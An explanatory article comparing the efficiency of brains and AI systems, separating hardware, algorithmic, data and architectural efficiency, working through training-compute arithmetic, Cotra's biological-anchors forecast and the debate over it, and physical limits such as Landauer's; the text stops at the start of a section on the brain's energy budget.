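# Hardware, algorithmic, data and architectural efficiency in comparisons of brains and AI

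## The four kinds of efficiency and how they multiply

The efficiency of a brain or an AI system is the ratio of what it can do to the resources it uses to learn or do it. The two are often compared because they share a broad design. A brain stores much of what it learns in synapses, the junctions between neurons, while an artificial neural network uses parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

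Published comparisons differ widely. The Stanford physicist Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, estimates that the brain is about a million times as energy-efficient as AI and about 100,000 times as data-efficient. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks AI has "probably" already caught up on energy efficiency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, tentatively suggested that language models use their parameters about as well as the brain uses its synapses, but need to learn from far more words.

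"Efficiency" can refer to at least four ratios: energy per operation, computation per capability, experience per skill, and capability per parameter. Claims that seem to conflict could therefore all be right, if they concern different ratios. The distinction matters most in forecasting. Some forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution, start from an estimate of the brain's computation and multiply it by a factor for how much less (or more) efficient machines may be. A forecaster who takes that factor from a comparison of energy and applies it to computation gets a wrong date, even if both numbers are accurate.

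### Definitions and units

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating point operation, such as a multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Neurons do not perform floating point operations, so a FLOP figure for a brain is roughly the number of operations a computer would need to do the same work.

Hardware efficiency is the number of operations performed per joule of energy, whatever the operations achieve. A chip that delivers 10¹² FLOP per joule has the same hardware efficiency whether it runs an excellent language model or multiplies random numbers.

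Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation, in FLOP, a system needs to reach a given capability. It differs between training, which sets the system's parameters, and inference, which is running the finished system. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times fewer training FLOP. Developers sometimes give up efficiency in training or inference to gain it in the other. According to the tutorial chapter *Scaling laws*, Meta trained its Llama 3 8B model on about 94 times as much text per parameter as would have made the best use of the training computation. Meta did this on purpose, because a small, heavily trained model takes little computation to run.

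Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given capability. The unit of experience depends on the task, such as words for language, frames for vision or trials for a game. Computation is not part of the definition, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) accordingly measures data efficiency by how good a model can get from a fixed text with unlimited computation.

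Architectural efficiency is how much capability a system gets from a given number of parameters or synapses, and how many operations it spends on each one. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures the capability part by finding how large a model from a reference family would need to be to match the tested model, then dividing that size by the tested model's actual size. Among open models released since 2023, the best value of this ratio doubled about every 3.3 months.

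That growth rate does not hold for every capability. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models of known size up to 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. Newer models did not answer detectably more of them than older models of the same size. Li's explanation is that better training can fit reasoning into fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a contest began, takes a minimum number of bits to store, however good the training is. So anyone who says how many times more efficient a model is per parameter needs to specify the capability.

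Cannell's essay opens with an earlier attempt at this kind of separation. Its list has six entries:

- energy efficiency, in operations per joule
- spatial efficiency, in operations per square or cubic millimetre
- speed efficiency, as the delay on important learned tasks
- circuit efficiency, as the size and number of steps a circuit needs for basic tasks
- data efficiency, in samples, observations or bits
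- software efficiency, the fit between learned algorithms and important tasks, which Cannell set aside

Energy efficiency in Cannell's list is the same as hardware efficiency here, and data efficiency is the same in both schemes. Circuit efficiency overlaps with both algorithmic and architectural efficiency because it counts size and steps together. Space and speed matter a great deal to anyone building a machine, and Cannell needed them because he wanted to know how close the brain comes to physical limits. A count of total FLOP or total joules doesn't include them.

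### From parameters to joules

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the network makes a forward pass: every parameter multiplies some number, and the product goes into a sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Running the model takes only this pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value in the network, at 2 FLOP apiece. The total is then 6 FLOP per parameter per token in training against 2 in running, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives for the transformer, the standard design for language models. Counting each token as one step gives an accounting identity:

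training FLOP = (FLOP per parameter per step) × (parameters) × (steps)

energy = (training FLOP) × (joules per FLOP)

The first line is quite accurate for real systems. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Scaling laws* gives 3.8 × 10²⁵.

At a fixed capability, the whole first line of the identity describes algorithmic efficiency in training. Data efficiency determines the number of steps, and architectural efficiency determines the number of parameters and the operations spent on each, so both are components of algorithmic efficiency. Hardware efficiency appears only in the second line, as a separate factor that multiplies everything in the first. If a new method lets a model learn equally well from a tenth of the text, with nothing else changed, training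 FLOP fall by a factor of ten, which is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Crediting the method with a tenfold gain in data efficiency and a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would count the same gain twice.

Improving one component can also worsen another enough to reduce efficiency overall. Kim and colleagues restricted their models to 200 million tokens of web text, then made repeated passes over it, enlarged the models, tuned them to reduce overfitting and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with unlimited computation, an ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. But training three of their 300-million-parameter models for 16 passes each takes 48 times the FLOP of training one such model on a single pass. Here the number of steps is the number of distinct tokens times the number of passes, and data efficiency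 concerns only the distinct tokens.

The 6 also depends on the architecture, because it assumes that each parameter is used once per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many blocks. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses about 12.9 billion of them on any token, which lowers the figure to about 1.6 FLOP per parameter per token in training. Models that reuse the same parameters at several depths have a figure above 6. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, compared one model of each type with a standard transformer. The parameter-sharing model looked efficient for its size but inefficient for its FLOP, and the reverse was true of the mixture-of-experts model. Architectural efficiency therefore needs two numbers, one relative to size and one relative to FLOP. Which parameters to count can again depend on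 the capability, since Li found that total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's factual knowledge better than active parameters do.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, give a measured case of hardware multiplying from outside. They tracked language models small enough for a personal computer from 2023 to 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, which they split into a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, and there the split was 3.1 and 5.9. The model factor is the same both times. The chip factor differs because newer chips also finish each answer sooner, and a figure in watts leaves time out. (The 3.1 is a rise in the share of queries that the small models answered at least as well as a leading one, from 23.2% to 71.3%. It is not a saving of FLOP at fixed capability, so it is not algorithmic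 efficiency in the strict sense.)

The two lines of the identity are a little less separate in practice than in theory. Setting most of a network's parameters to zero can cut its theoretical FLOP by orders of magnitude, but Dehghani and colleagues point out that the speed-up is much smaller, because on current hardware fetching a number from memory takes far more time and energy than multiplying it. An architecture that saves FLOP may therefore use more joules per FLOP.

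### A worked example

The table below applies the identity to a brain and to an illustrative model. The brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, learns for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) and draws 20 watts. It performs the equivalent of 10 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a contested figure based on neuroscience estimates. The model has a trillion parameters, trains on 16.7 trillion tokens and runs on chips that deliver 10¹² FLOP per joule, a round number.

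| Quantity | Brain | Illustrative model | Model relative to brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses or parameters | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 100 times fewer |
| Steps | 10⁹ seconds | 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens | about 17,000 times more |
| FLOP per synapse or parameter per step | 10 | 6 | 0.6 times |
| Total FLOP for learning | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 100 times more |
| Joules per FLOP | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 50 times more |
| Total energy for learning | 2 × 10¹⁰ J | 10¹⁴ J | 5,000 times more |

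The ratios multiply as the identity requires: 0.6 × 0.01 × 16,700 is about 100, and 100 × 50 is 5,000. From the same table, one could report that the model is about 17,000, 100, 50 or 5,000 times less efficient, or that it does its work with a hundredth of the connections.

The ratios in the table compare only inputs, but efficiency has to be compared at equal capability. They understate the model's efficiency if it is more capable than a 32-year-old person, and overstate it if the model is less capable. Present systems are well ahead of most people at some tasks and behind at others, so the size and direction of the correction depend on the task.

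The row for steps needs the most care because tokens and seconds are different units. Cannell divided human experience into moments of about 200 milliseconds, one for each word or glance. This gives 5 × 10⁹ steps in 10⁹ seconds, with each synapse performing 2 FLOP per step, and the model takes about 3,300 times as many steps as the brain. Ganguli instead counts words and estimates that a person is exposed to about a hundred million. Each synapse then performs 100 FLOP per word, and the model takes about 167,000 times as many steps. The brain's total is 10²⁴ FLOP under both counts, because counting fewer steps raises the FLOP per step in proportion. But the choice of unit, which the arithmetic doesn't settle, changes the apparent gap in data efficiency by a factor of 50.

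Uncertainty about the brain's computation doesn't affect the ratio of total energy. If the brain's true rate were 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the model would use 10 times more FLOP than the brain rather than 100, and 500 times more energy per FLOP rather than 50. The ratio of total energy would still be 5,000, because the brain's energy use is calculated from its power draw and age, without estimating its FLOP. This makes the energy comparison the easiest one to make with confidence. However, it is a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs, because it combines the efficiency of the chips with the efficiency of the learning.

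### Training a model and running a brain

A common error is to compare the energy used to train a model with the power of a waking brain, which ignores the difference between training and running. In its crudest form the units do not match, because the model's figure is a total in joules or kilowatt-hours and the brain's is 20 watts. Ganguli's version does compare power with power. The essay sets the brain's 20 watts against the tens of megawatts that training a language model can draw, and calls the result an energy gap of six orders of magnitude.

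But a comparison of power leaves out how long each process lasts. At 20 megawatts, the illustrative model would use its 10¹⁴ joules in about 58 days, while the brain in the table learns for 200 times as long. A power ratio of a million therefore corresponds to an energy ratio of 5,000, which is still large. The objection about power does not affect Ganguli's separate comparison of data, about ten trillion words against a hundred million.

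Running is another matter again. For one token the illustrative model needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP, or 2 joules. The brain uses 20 joules a second, which comes to 4 joules a word at Cannell's rate of five words a second. The same two systems that stand 5,000 to 1 in the energy of learning are about level in the energy of use, even though the model's hardware needs 50 times more energy per FLOP. The model makes up the difference by having so few parameters. (The brain blurs the distinction somewhat, because it goes on learning while it works and its 20 watts pay for both.)

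Altman had this comparison in mind. The Mainstream's *Sam Altman defends AI energy use, compares ChatGPT efficiency to humans* (2026) quotes his complaint that critics compare the training of a model with a person's "one inference query". *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) collects published figures for an ordinary chatbot answer, which range from 0.24 watt-hours for Google's Gemini to 0.34 for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is about 1,200 joules, which a brain uses in one minute. The brain of a person who answers a question in five seconds therefore uses about a twelfth of the chatbot's energy. For a page of text that takes the person half an hour, the chatbot uses about a thirtieth of the brain's energy, provided the answers are equally good. Altman's "probably" is reasonable for slow tasks, but the ChatGPT figure predates newer models that may use more energy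 on hard questions.

Altman also argued that training a person takes a lot of energy, counting twenty years of food and all of human evolution. A body uses roughly 100 watts, so twenty years of food comes to about 6 × 10¹⁰ joules. The illustrative training run uses some 1,600 times as much, but any number of machines can run copies of the resulting parameters, while every person has to grow up separately. If the illustrative model answers 100 billion queries over its lifetime, training adds 1,000 joules to each, slightly less than the energy used to answer it.

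## Analogy with evolved organisms as the source of the forecasting multiplier

The best-known forecast to start from the brain, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), applies one multiplier to running and another to learning. It estimates how much computation training a transformative model would take with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. Cotra was then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

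Such a forecast starts with a quantity called the biological anchor and multiplies it by a factor called the efficiency multiplier. Cotra bases the multipliers partly on an analogy with other technologies, arguing that machines tend to be less efficient than the organs and organisms that do the same job, so AI is probably less efficient than the brain.

### The training formula

Cotra's main estimates use one formula:

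training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, explains the unit with reading. People read three or four words a second, so a model that gets through 3,000 to 4,000 words in a second of clock time covers about 1,000 subjective seconds. Cotra's median for F is 10¹⁶.
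- H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It could be about a second for predicting the next word, and years for a skill that pays off slowly.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, which Cotra derives from F.
- K and α are constants from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, each one horizon long. Cotra's median for α is 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many data points.

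This is the same accounting as in the identity for training FLOP. F is the computation per step, and the other terms give the number of steps.

At the median values, the model needs about 10¹³ data points, and the formula gives 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of horizon. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of medians, which gave results centred about ten times higher. The median is 10³¹ FLOP for horizons of up to 17 minutes, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for horizons of up to 1.7 weeks, and 10³⁸ FLOP for horizons of up to 32 years. Cotra calls the horizon length, H, the biggest source of uncertainty, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* later concluded that it is quite hard to make quantitative predictions from it.

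These three estimates together get 65% of the weight in the forecast. Anchors based on the size of the genome and on the computation of all animal brains over evolution get 10% each, and an anchor based on the computation of one brain over a human lifetime gets 5%. The remaining 10% goes to the possibility that every anchor is too low.

A developer can afford the training run in a given year if

(training FLOP with 2020 methods) ÷ (algorithmic gain since 2020) ≤ (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars for one run)

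Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years and that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The resulting median year is 2052, which now looks late. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement, which depends on the multipliers, and relatively little on these three trends.

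### The two multipliers

Cotra's median for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. To get F, Cotra multiplied this by ten and widened the uncertainty. Some adjustment is necessary because the brain's figure doesn't change from year to year, while a model built with 1980 methods would surely need more FLOP than one built with 2020 methods. The multiplier therefore has to reflect how good algorithms were in 2020.

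The factor of ten is based on several kinds of evidence. One is a comparison of technologies with their natural counterparts, which mostly concerns energy. Cotra also compared AI models with animals whose brains perform similar amounts of computation, and judged AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, to be about as sophisticated as a bee. Two more general considerations roughly cancel, since natural selection had a very long time to optimise brains, but engineers can plan ahead and copy what evolution found. Cotra then took off about an order of magnitude because a transformative model can do without many skills that our ancestors needed.

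Only the comparison with animals directly measures capability against FLOP, but it is vague. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the report and the dispute that followed, the blogger Scott Alexander asks what the bee and AlphaStar are supposed to be equally impressive at: "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?"

Cotra sets P in proportion to F, and P determines the amount of data, so training FLOP rise with F to the power 1 + α, or about 1.8. The factor of ten in FLOP per subjective second therefore increases training FLOP about 63 times, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude.

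The other multiplier applies to the lifetime anchor, the 10²⁴ FLOP that the brain in the worked example performs in 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a distribution with a median of about three orders of magnitude, which gives a median requirement of about 10²⁷ FLOP. The distribution has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards larger requirements. According to the report, Cotra chose the median "somewhat arbitrarily".

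Cotra then raised the estimate again, on economic grounds. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If that amount or a little more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the anchor. The last factor of ten is based on the fact that no company had built transformative AI by 2020, rather than on a comparison between brains and machines.

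Cotra left the median of the evolution anchor unchanged at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The report names ways to improve on natural selection, such as smaller populations and less noisy measures of fitness, which would justify a multiplier below one. But Cotra suspected that 10⁴¹ was too low, and called leaving it alone an "easy fudge" to compensate. Another reason was that a lower figure would have fallen below the long-horizon estimate, which seemed odd for a hypothesis that assumes worse optimisation methods. The multipliers thus depend a good deal on how Cotra wanted the anchors to compare with one another.

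### Cotra's four reasons for a factor of 1,000

Cotra gives four reasons why the lifetime anchor needs a larger multiplier than the brain's FLOP/s. They concern different kinds of efficiency.

| Reason | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Models train on many lifetimes of data: about 100 for GPT-3, 200 for the Dota-playing OpenAI Five and 10,000 for AlphaStar | Data efficiency | 2 to 4 orders of magnitude in experience |
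| A larger model also needs more data, so its size raises training FLOP twice | Architectural efficiency, with a knock-on effect on data | About 2 orders of magnitude in training FLOP for each one in F |
| Lifetime computation resembles the energy it takes to manufacture an artifact | Energy and cost, by analogy with other technologies | 3 to 5 orders of magnitude |
| Babies may be born with priors, meaning knowledge that precedes any experience, such as what faces look like | Priors | "Somewhat more" computation |

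The argument from data is the best supported, because it uses real training runs. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 billion seconds to read. But the ratio of two learners' experience equals the ratio of their FLOP only if both do the same amount of computation per step, and GPT-3 did far less than a brain. For GPT-3's roughly 10¹¹ parameters, the identity gives about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the lifetime anchor, even though the model trained on 100 lifetimes of text.

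The factor of 1,000 follows if a transformative model needs 100 lifetimes of data and runs on ten times the brain's FLOP/s, though Cotra doesn't derive it this way. Using AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes instead gives a factor of 100,000.

The main formula likewise implies a multiplier of 100,000 for the shortest horizon. It requires about 10¹³ data points, which at one second each add up to 10,000 lifetimes. So a forecaster who fully accepts the arguments about data and model size ends up with the main formula, and the lifetime anchor no longer affects the estimate. Cotra says much the same, noting that the lifetime hypothesis predicts orders of magnitude less computation than current models suggest, even with a horizon under one second. The factor of 1,000 is best read as a compromise between the anchor and the reasons against it.

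Three of the reasons also overlap. The effect of model size on data is one cause of the large data requirements in the first row of the table, so multiplying the two would count some data twice. Priors are another cause, since GPT-3's 100 lifetimes already include time spent learning things that babies may know at birth.

Beyond that, priors add to the requirement more than they multiply it. Cotra suggests that a model may need a constant amount of extra learning to catch up, or that researchers may need some trial and error to build the priors in. If catching up took as much computation as an entire human lifetime, it would double the lifetime anchor, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude. (If catching up meant repeating a good part of evolution, the cost would be enormous, but then the lifetime would be the wrong anchor.)

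The remaining analogy, with manufacturing, is the only one of the four that is independent of the others and the only one that doesn't come from learning systems.

### Comparing technologies with their natural counterparts

The figures for manufacturing come from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on the report. He compared engineered and evolved solutions to the same problems, and estimated how much worse the engineered ones are. His estimates are informal, and he describes several of the inputs as guesses.

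| Technology | Measure | Compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 100 times worse |
| Photodetector | Performance at a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Solar panel | Conversion of sunlight | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy cost of making it | 10,000 times worse |
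| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay the energy cost of making it | 100 times worse |
| V100, an Nvidia chip | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100, an Nvidia chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |

One example of the method compares a dialysis machine with a kidney. The machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages about 170 watts, while a kidney probably uses about half a watt.

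Cotra summarises human designs as 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse than evolved organisms on energy use and 3 to 5 worse on manufacturing cost. Christiano's own summary is less favourable to engineers, putting the gap at 2 to 3 orders of magnitude on energy or mass and a further 2 to 4 on manufacturing. Cotra matched energy use to the brain's FLOP/s and manufacturing to its lifetime FLOP, so the lifetime anchor gets the larger multiplier.

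But chips account for part of any energy gap, so a ratio of energy is not a ratio of FLOP. Christiano put the V100 at 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts and the brain at 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, which gives the brain 300 times as many FLOP per joule. He then reduced this to about 30 times, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, mainly because the brain probably needs less numerical precision, the chip moves more data per operation, and 1,000 trillion is a high estimate for the brain.

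If AI as a whole follows the general pattern, it uses 100 times more energy than the brain, taking the midpoint of Cotra's range. If chips account for a factor of 30, a factor of about 3 remains for FLOP, compared with the 10 that Cotra used. At the ends of both ranges, the remaining factor ranges from 100 times more FLOP than the brain to 10 times fewer. The energy comparison is therefore compatible with Cotra's multiplier, but also with none, or with one below 1.

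The same subtraction turns 3 to 5 orders of magnitude for manufacturing into 1 to 4 for FLOP, and lowers the midpoint from a factor of 10,000 to about 300. Similarly, the illustrative model in the previous section used 5,000 times the brain's energy for learning, which is within Cotra's range for manufacturing, but only 100 times the FLOP.

The analogy between learning and manufacturing is also doubtful. Christiano estimates that manufacturing a brain takes about 2 kilowatt-hours, the food energy in 1.4 kilograms of tissue. Running the brain at 20 watts for 10⁹ seconds takes about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, and the lifetime anchor counts the computation done in those seconds. By this accounting, a lifetime of learning is ongoing energy use added up over 32 years, so the smaller ratio should apply. Training does resemble manufacturing in that a developer pays for it once, before the model does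 any useful work.

For the machine, the "energy" of manufacture is mostly a price converted into energy. Christiano took a price of about $3,000 per V100, counted twenty of them to match the brain's FLOP/s, and converted the $60,000 total into 1.2 million kilowatt-hours at five cents each. The result is nearly six orders of magnitude above the brain's 2 kilowatt-hours. Christiano thought this was too high and lowered it to about five orders of magnitude in the text, while the summary table lists four. A price like this reflects research costs and the state of the chip industry, and does not measure how many FLOP it takes to learn a language.

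The ratios also change as technology improves. Christiano estimated that FLOP per joule rose by about three orders of magnitude from the chips of 2000 to the V100. A forecaster who based the multiplier on the chips of 2000 would therefore have made it about 1,000 times larger than one who used the V100, although better chips don't change the number of FLOP an algorithm needs. Alexander raises the same problem with solar power, which was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

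Even for energy efficiency alone, the multiplier depends on how performance is measured. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine flying machines. The best animal was 2 to 8 times more efficient than the best machine at moving mass over distance. On distance per unit of energy, ignoring mass, the best animal was 3,000 to 20,000 times more efficient. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster could take either as the multiplier from flight. The choice is harder for AI because there is no agreed unit of intelligence to replace mass and distance.

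The choice of examples also makes engineers look better than they are. Christiano notes that for many organs, an artificial version 100 times less efficient would be useless to a patient, so hardly anyone has tried to build one, and the sample leaves these cases out. The sample also mixes mature technologies with new ones, while a forecast of the first transformative AI depends on how efficient machines are when they first match nature. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) outlines a systematic study of five questions, including this one, and lists 32 candidate problems, from hovering to liver function. It reports no results, so the informal sample remains the main evidence for the analogy.

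### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with past forecasters and Open Philanthropy. Its central argument is an analogy with power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their FLOP seems more sensible only because we know less about it.

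Yudkowsky's objection goes further than the problem with Christiano's ratios. If it is right, correctly separating FLOP from joules would not fix the forecast, because we could not infer how many FLOP a machine needs from how many a brain uses. The essay's historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. His projection of computing power was accurate to within about two years, and he estimated the brain at 10¹³ FLOP/s, only a hundredth of Cotra's figure, but human-level AI did not arrive when he predicted.

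Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) responds to the power argument. Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, says a forecast based on watts would be worth doing under certain conditions. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, not counting wasted power. It would need to have shown insect-like abilities at about the power of an insect's brain, and to be starting to succeed at vision and speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of a human brain's power. There would also have to be no better measure. Karnofsky thinks computation meets these conditions and power doesn't, since the main use of extra power is to do more computation.

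I see no good way for a defender of watts to get around the first condition, and the reply does answer the claim that the two resources are equally uninformative. But it gives weaker support for any particular multiplier. It is well established that AI improves with computation, but this could be true whether machines need a tenth of the brain's FLOP or a thousand times as many. Setting the ratio requires the comparison with insects, which again depends on judging how a StarCraft player compares with a bee.

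Alexander collects several comments on the essay that use the history of AI to defend the focus on computation. In the top-voted one, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argues that computation has grown by many orders of magnitude over the decades while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and that on plausible ways of dividing the credit, hardware explains more of the progress than software does. He concludes that a forecast should give computation the most attention.

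Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that old methods could match new ones with any realistic amount of computation. No amount seems likely to turn a 1960s-style chatbot into GPT-3, for example. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and gains little beyond it. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be only modestly better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving beyond that range.

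Christiano's chess figures are consistent with this. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern algorithms, a team could have won it while spending about 50 times less on computation, and with modern hardware, over 1,000 times less. But at the 2015 level of play, software looks far more important, because the old algorithms barely improve when scaled up that far. A single efficiency ratio between two algorithms therefore exists only at a level of capability that both can reach. Charlie Steiner was more pessimistic about forecasting. He concluded that better software could change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that this change would be much less predictable than changes in hardware.

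Kosoy suggested that Xu's account could justify treating the brain's computation as an upper bound on the computation needed to match it. If researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever computation they have, they will match the brain by the time they have as much computation as it uses, and sooner if the brain's algorithm is not the best. This argument implies a multiplier of at most 1, while Cotra's are 10 and 1,000. The two positions are consistent only if algorithms improve enough between 2020 and the arrival of brain-scale computation to close the gap. Kosoy was also suspicious of the idea that one smooth relation between computation and performance holds across very different algorithms.

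Karnofsky defends a looser bound. He argues that once a developer can afford to train a very large model by brute force, transformative AI should be possible by that route or a cheaper one, so the forecast doesn't depend on deep learning succeeding first. Yudkowsky replies that the brute-force route may not work at all. He expected the GPT design, trained at the scale Cotra calculated, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Language models have since gone far past that point, but developers also changed their architecture and training, so this progress doesn't directly test his prediction.

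The two also disagree about which way to adjust the multiplier. Yudkowsky expects new methods to learn less like evolution and more like a child, which would make Cotra's requirement too high. He also thinks the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. Karnofsky would not bet on AI software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's in the coming decades. Neither supports his view with a measurement. Yudkowsky's figure that neurons and synapses are 500,000 times further from the thermodynamic limit than ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, is about energy. By the essay's own argument about the 20 watts, it can't be used to infer how efficiently the brain uses computation.

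After the dispute, Alexander saw a modest use for Christiano's table. He concluded that nature usually beats engineers by a finite amount, often a few orders of magnitude, and that forecasters can add this to their error bars. That seems about right for the width of the uncertainty, but it gives no reason to centre the estimate on 10 or 1,000 times the brain's FLOP, because most of the table measures something else.

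## Physical measurements of energy per operation

Christiano's list of ratios includes chips alongside dialysis machines and solar panels. Hardware efficiency can also be calculated more directly, from the minimum energy an operation needs, the power a chip or a brain draws, and the number of operations it performs. Physicists know the minimum energy exactly, and the power is easy to measure. The number of operations is easy to state for a chip but contested for a brain, and most disagreements about the brain's energy efficiency result from disagreement about that number.

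### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information has a minimum energy cost. Before the erasure the bit can be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one fixed value, so the memory has half as many possible states. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of states to fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by absorbing heat. The minimum is

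E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Landauer's limit caps the number of bits a brain can erase per second with a given amount of power. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records one attempt to work out how the limit applies to the brain. A brain that spent all of its 20 watts erasing bits at the minimum energy per bit would erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives 1.6 × 10²² because it uses too low a value for the limit. Both figures are millions of times higher than the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the worked example, so the limit does little to narrow estimates of the brain's computation.

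The limit also applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but neither brains nor commercial chips work this way.

### Why switches and wires cost more

A switch that used only the Landauer minimum of kT ln 2 would be useless, because heat would flip it at random. The probability of an accidental flip is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier between the two states, so at the Landauer minimum it is one half. For a chip that makes 10¹⁹ switches a second to have only about one error a day, the barrier has to be about 55 kT, which is 80 times the Landauer minimum. A circuit could in principle recover most of that energy, but ordinary transistors turn it into heat.

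Real transistors use more energy than this limit. Cannell estimates that a 2021 graphics chip performed about 10¹⁹ transistor switches a second on 100 watts, which is 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch, or about 3,500 times the limit. One arithmetic operation also takes many switches, and Cannell puts the smallest practical 8-bit multiplier at about 10,000 transistors.

Wires are the other large use of energy. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes (2023) explains why they use so much more than physics requires. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the same voltage for both because converting between the two at every transistor is very hard. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage nearly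 1,000 times higher than necessary uses nearly a million times more energy. Byrnes lists several devices that might allow lower voltages in wires, including tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches, but doubts that any of them will reach commercial chips soon.

Wire losses help explain why fetching a number from memory takes so much more energy than arithmetic. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on how far away the memory is. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) uses a simplified model of a neural network's energy use in which a memory access takes only five times as much energy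 as an addition, which is more realistic for a small memory right beside the processor.

### The brain's energy budget

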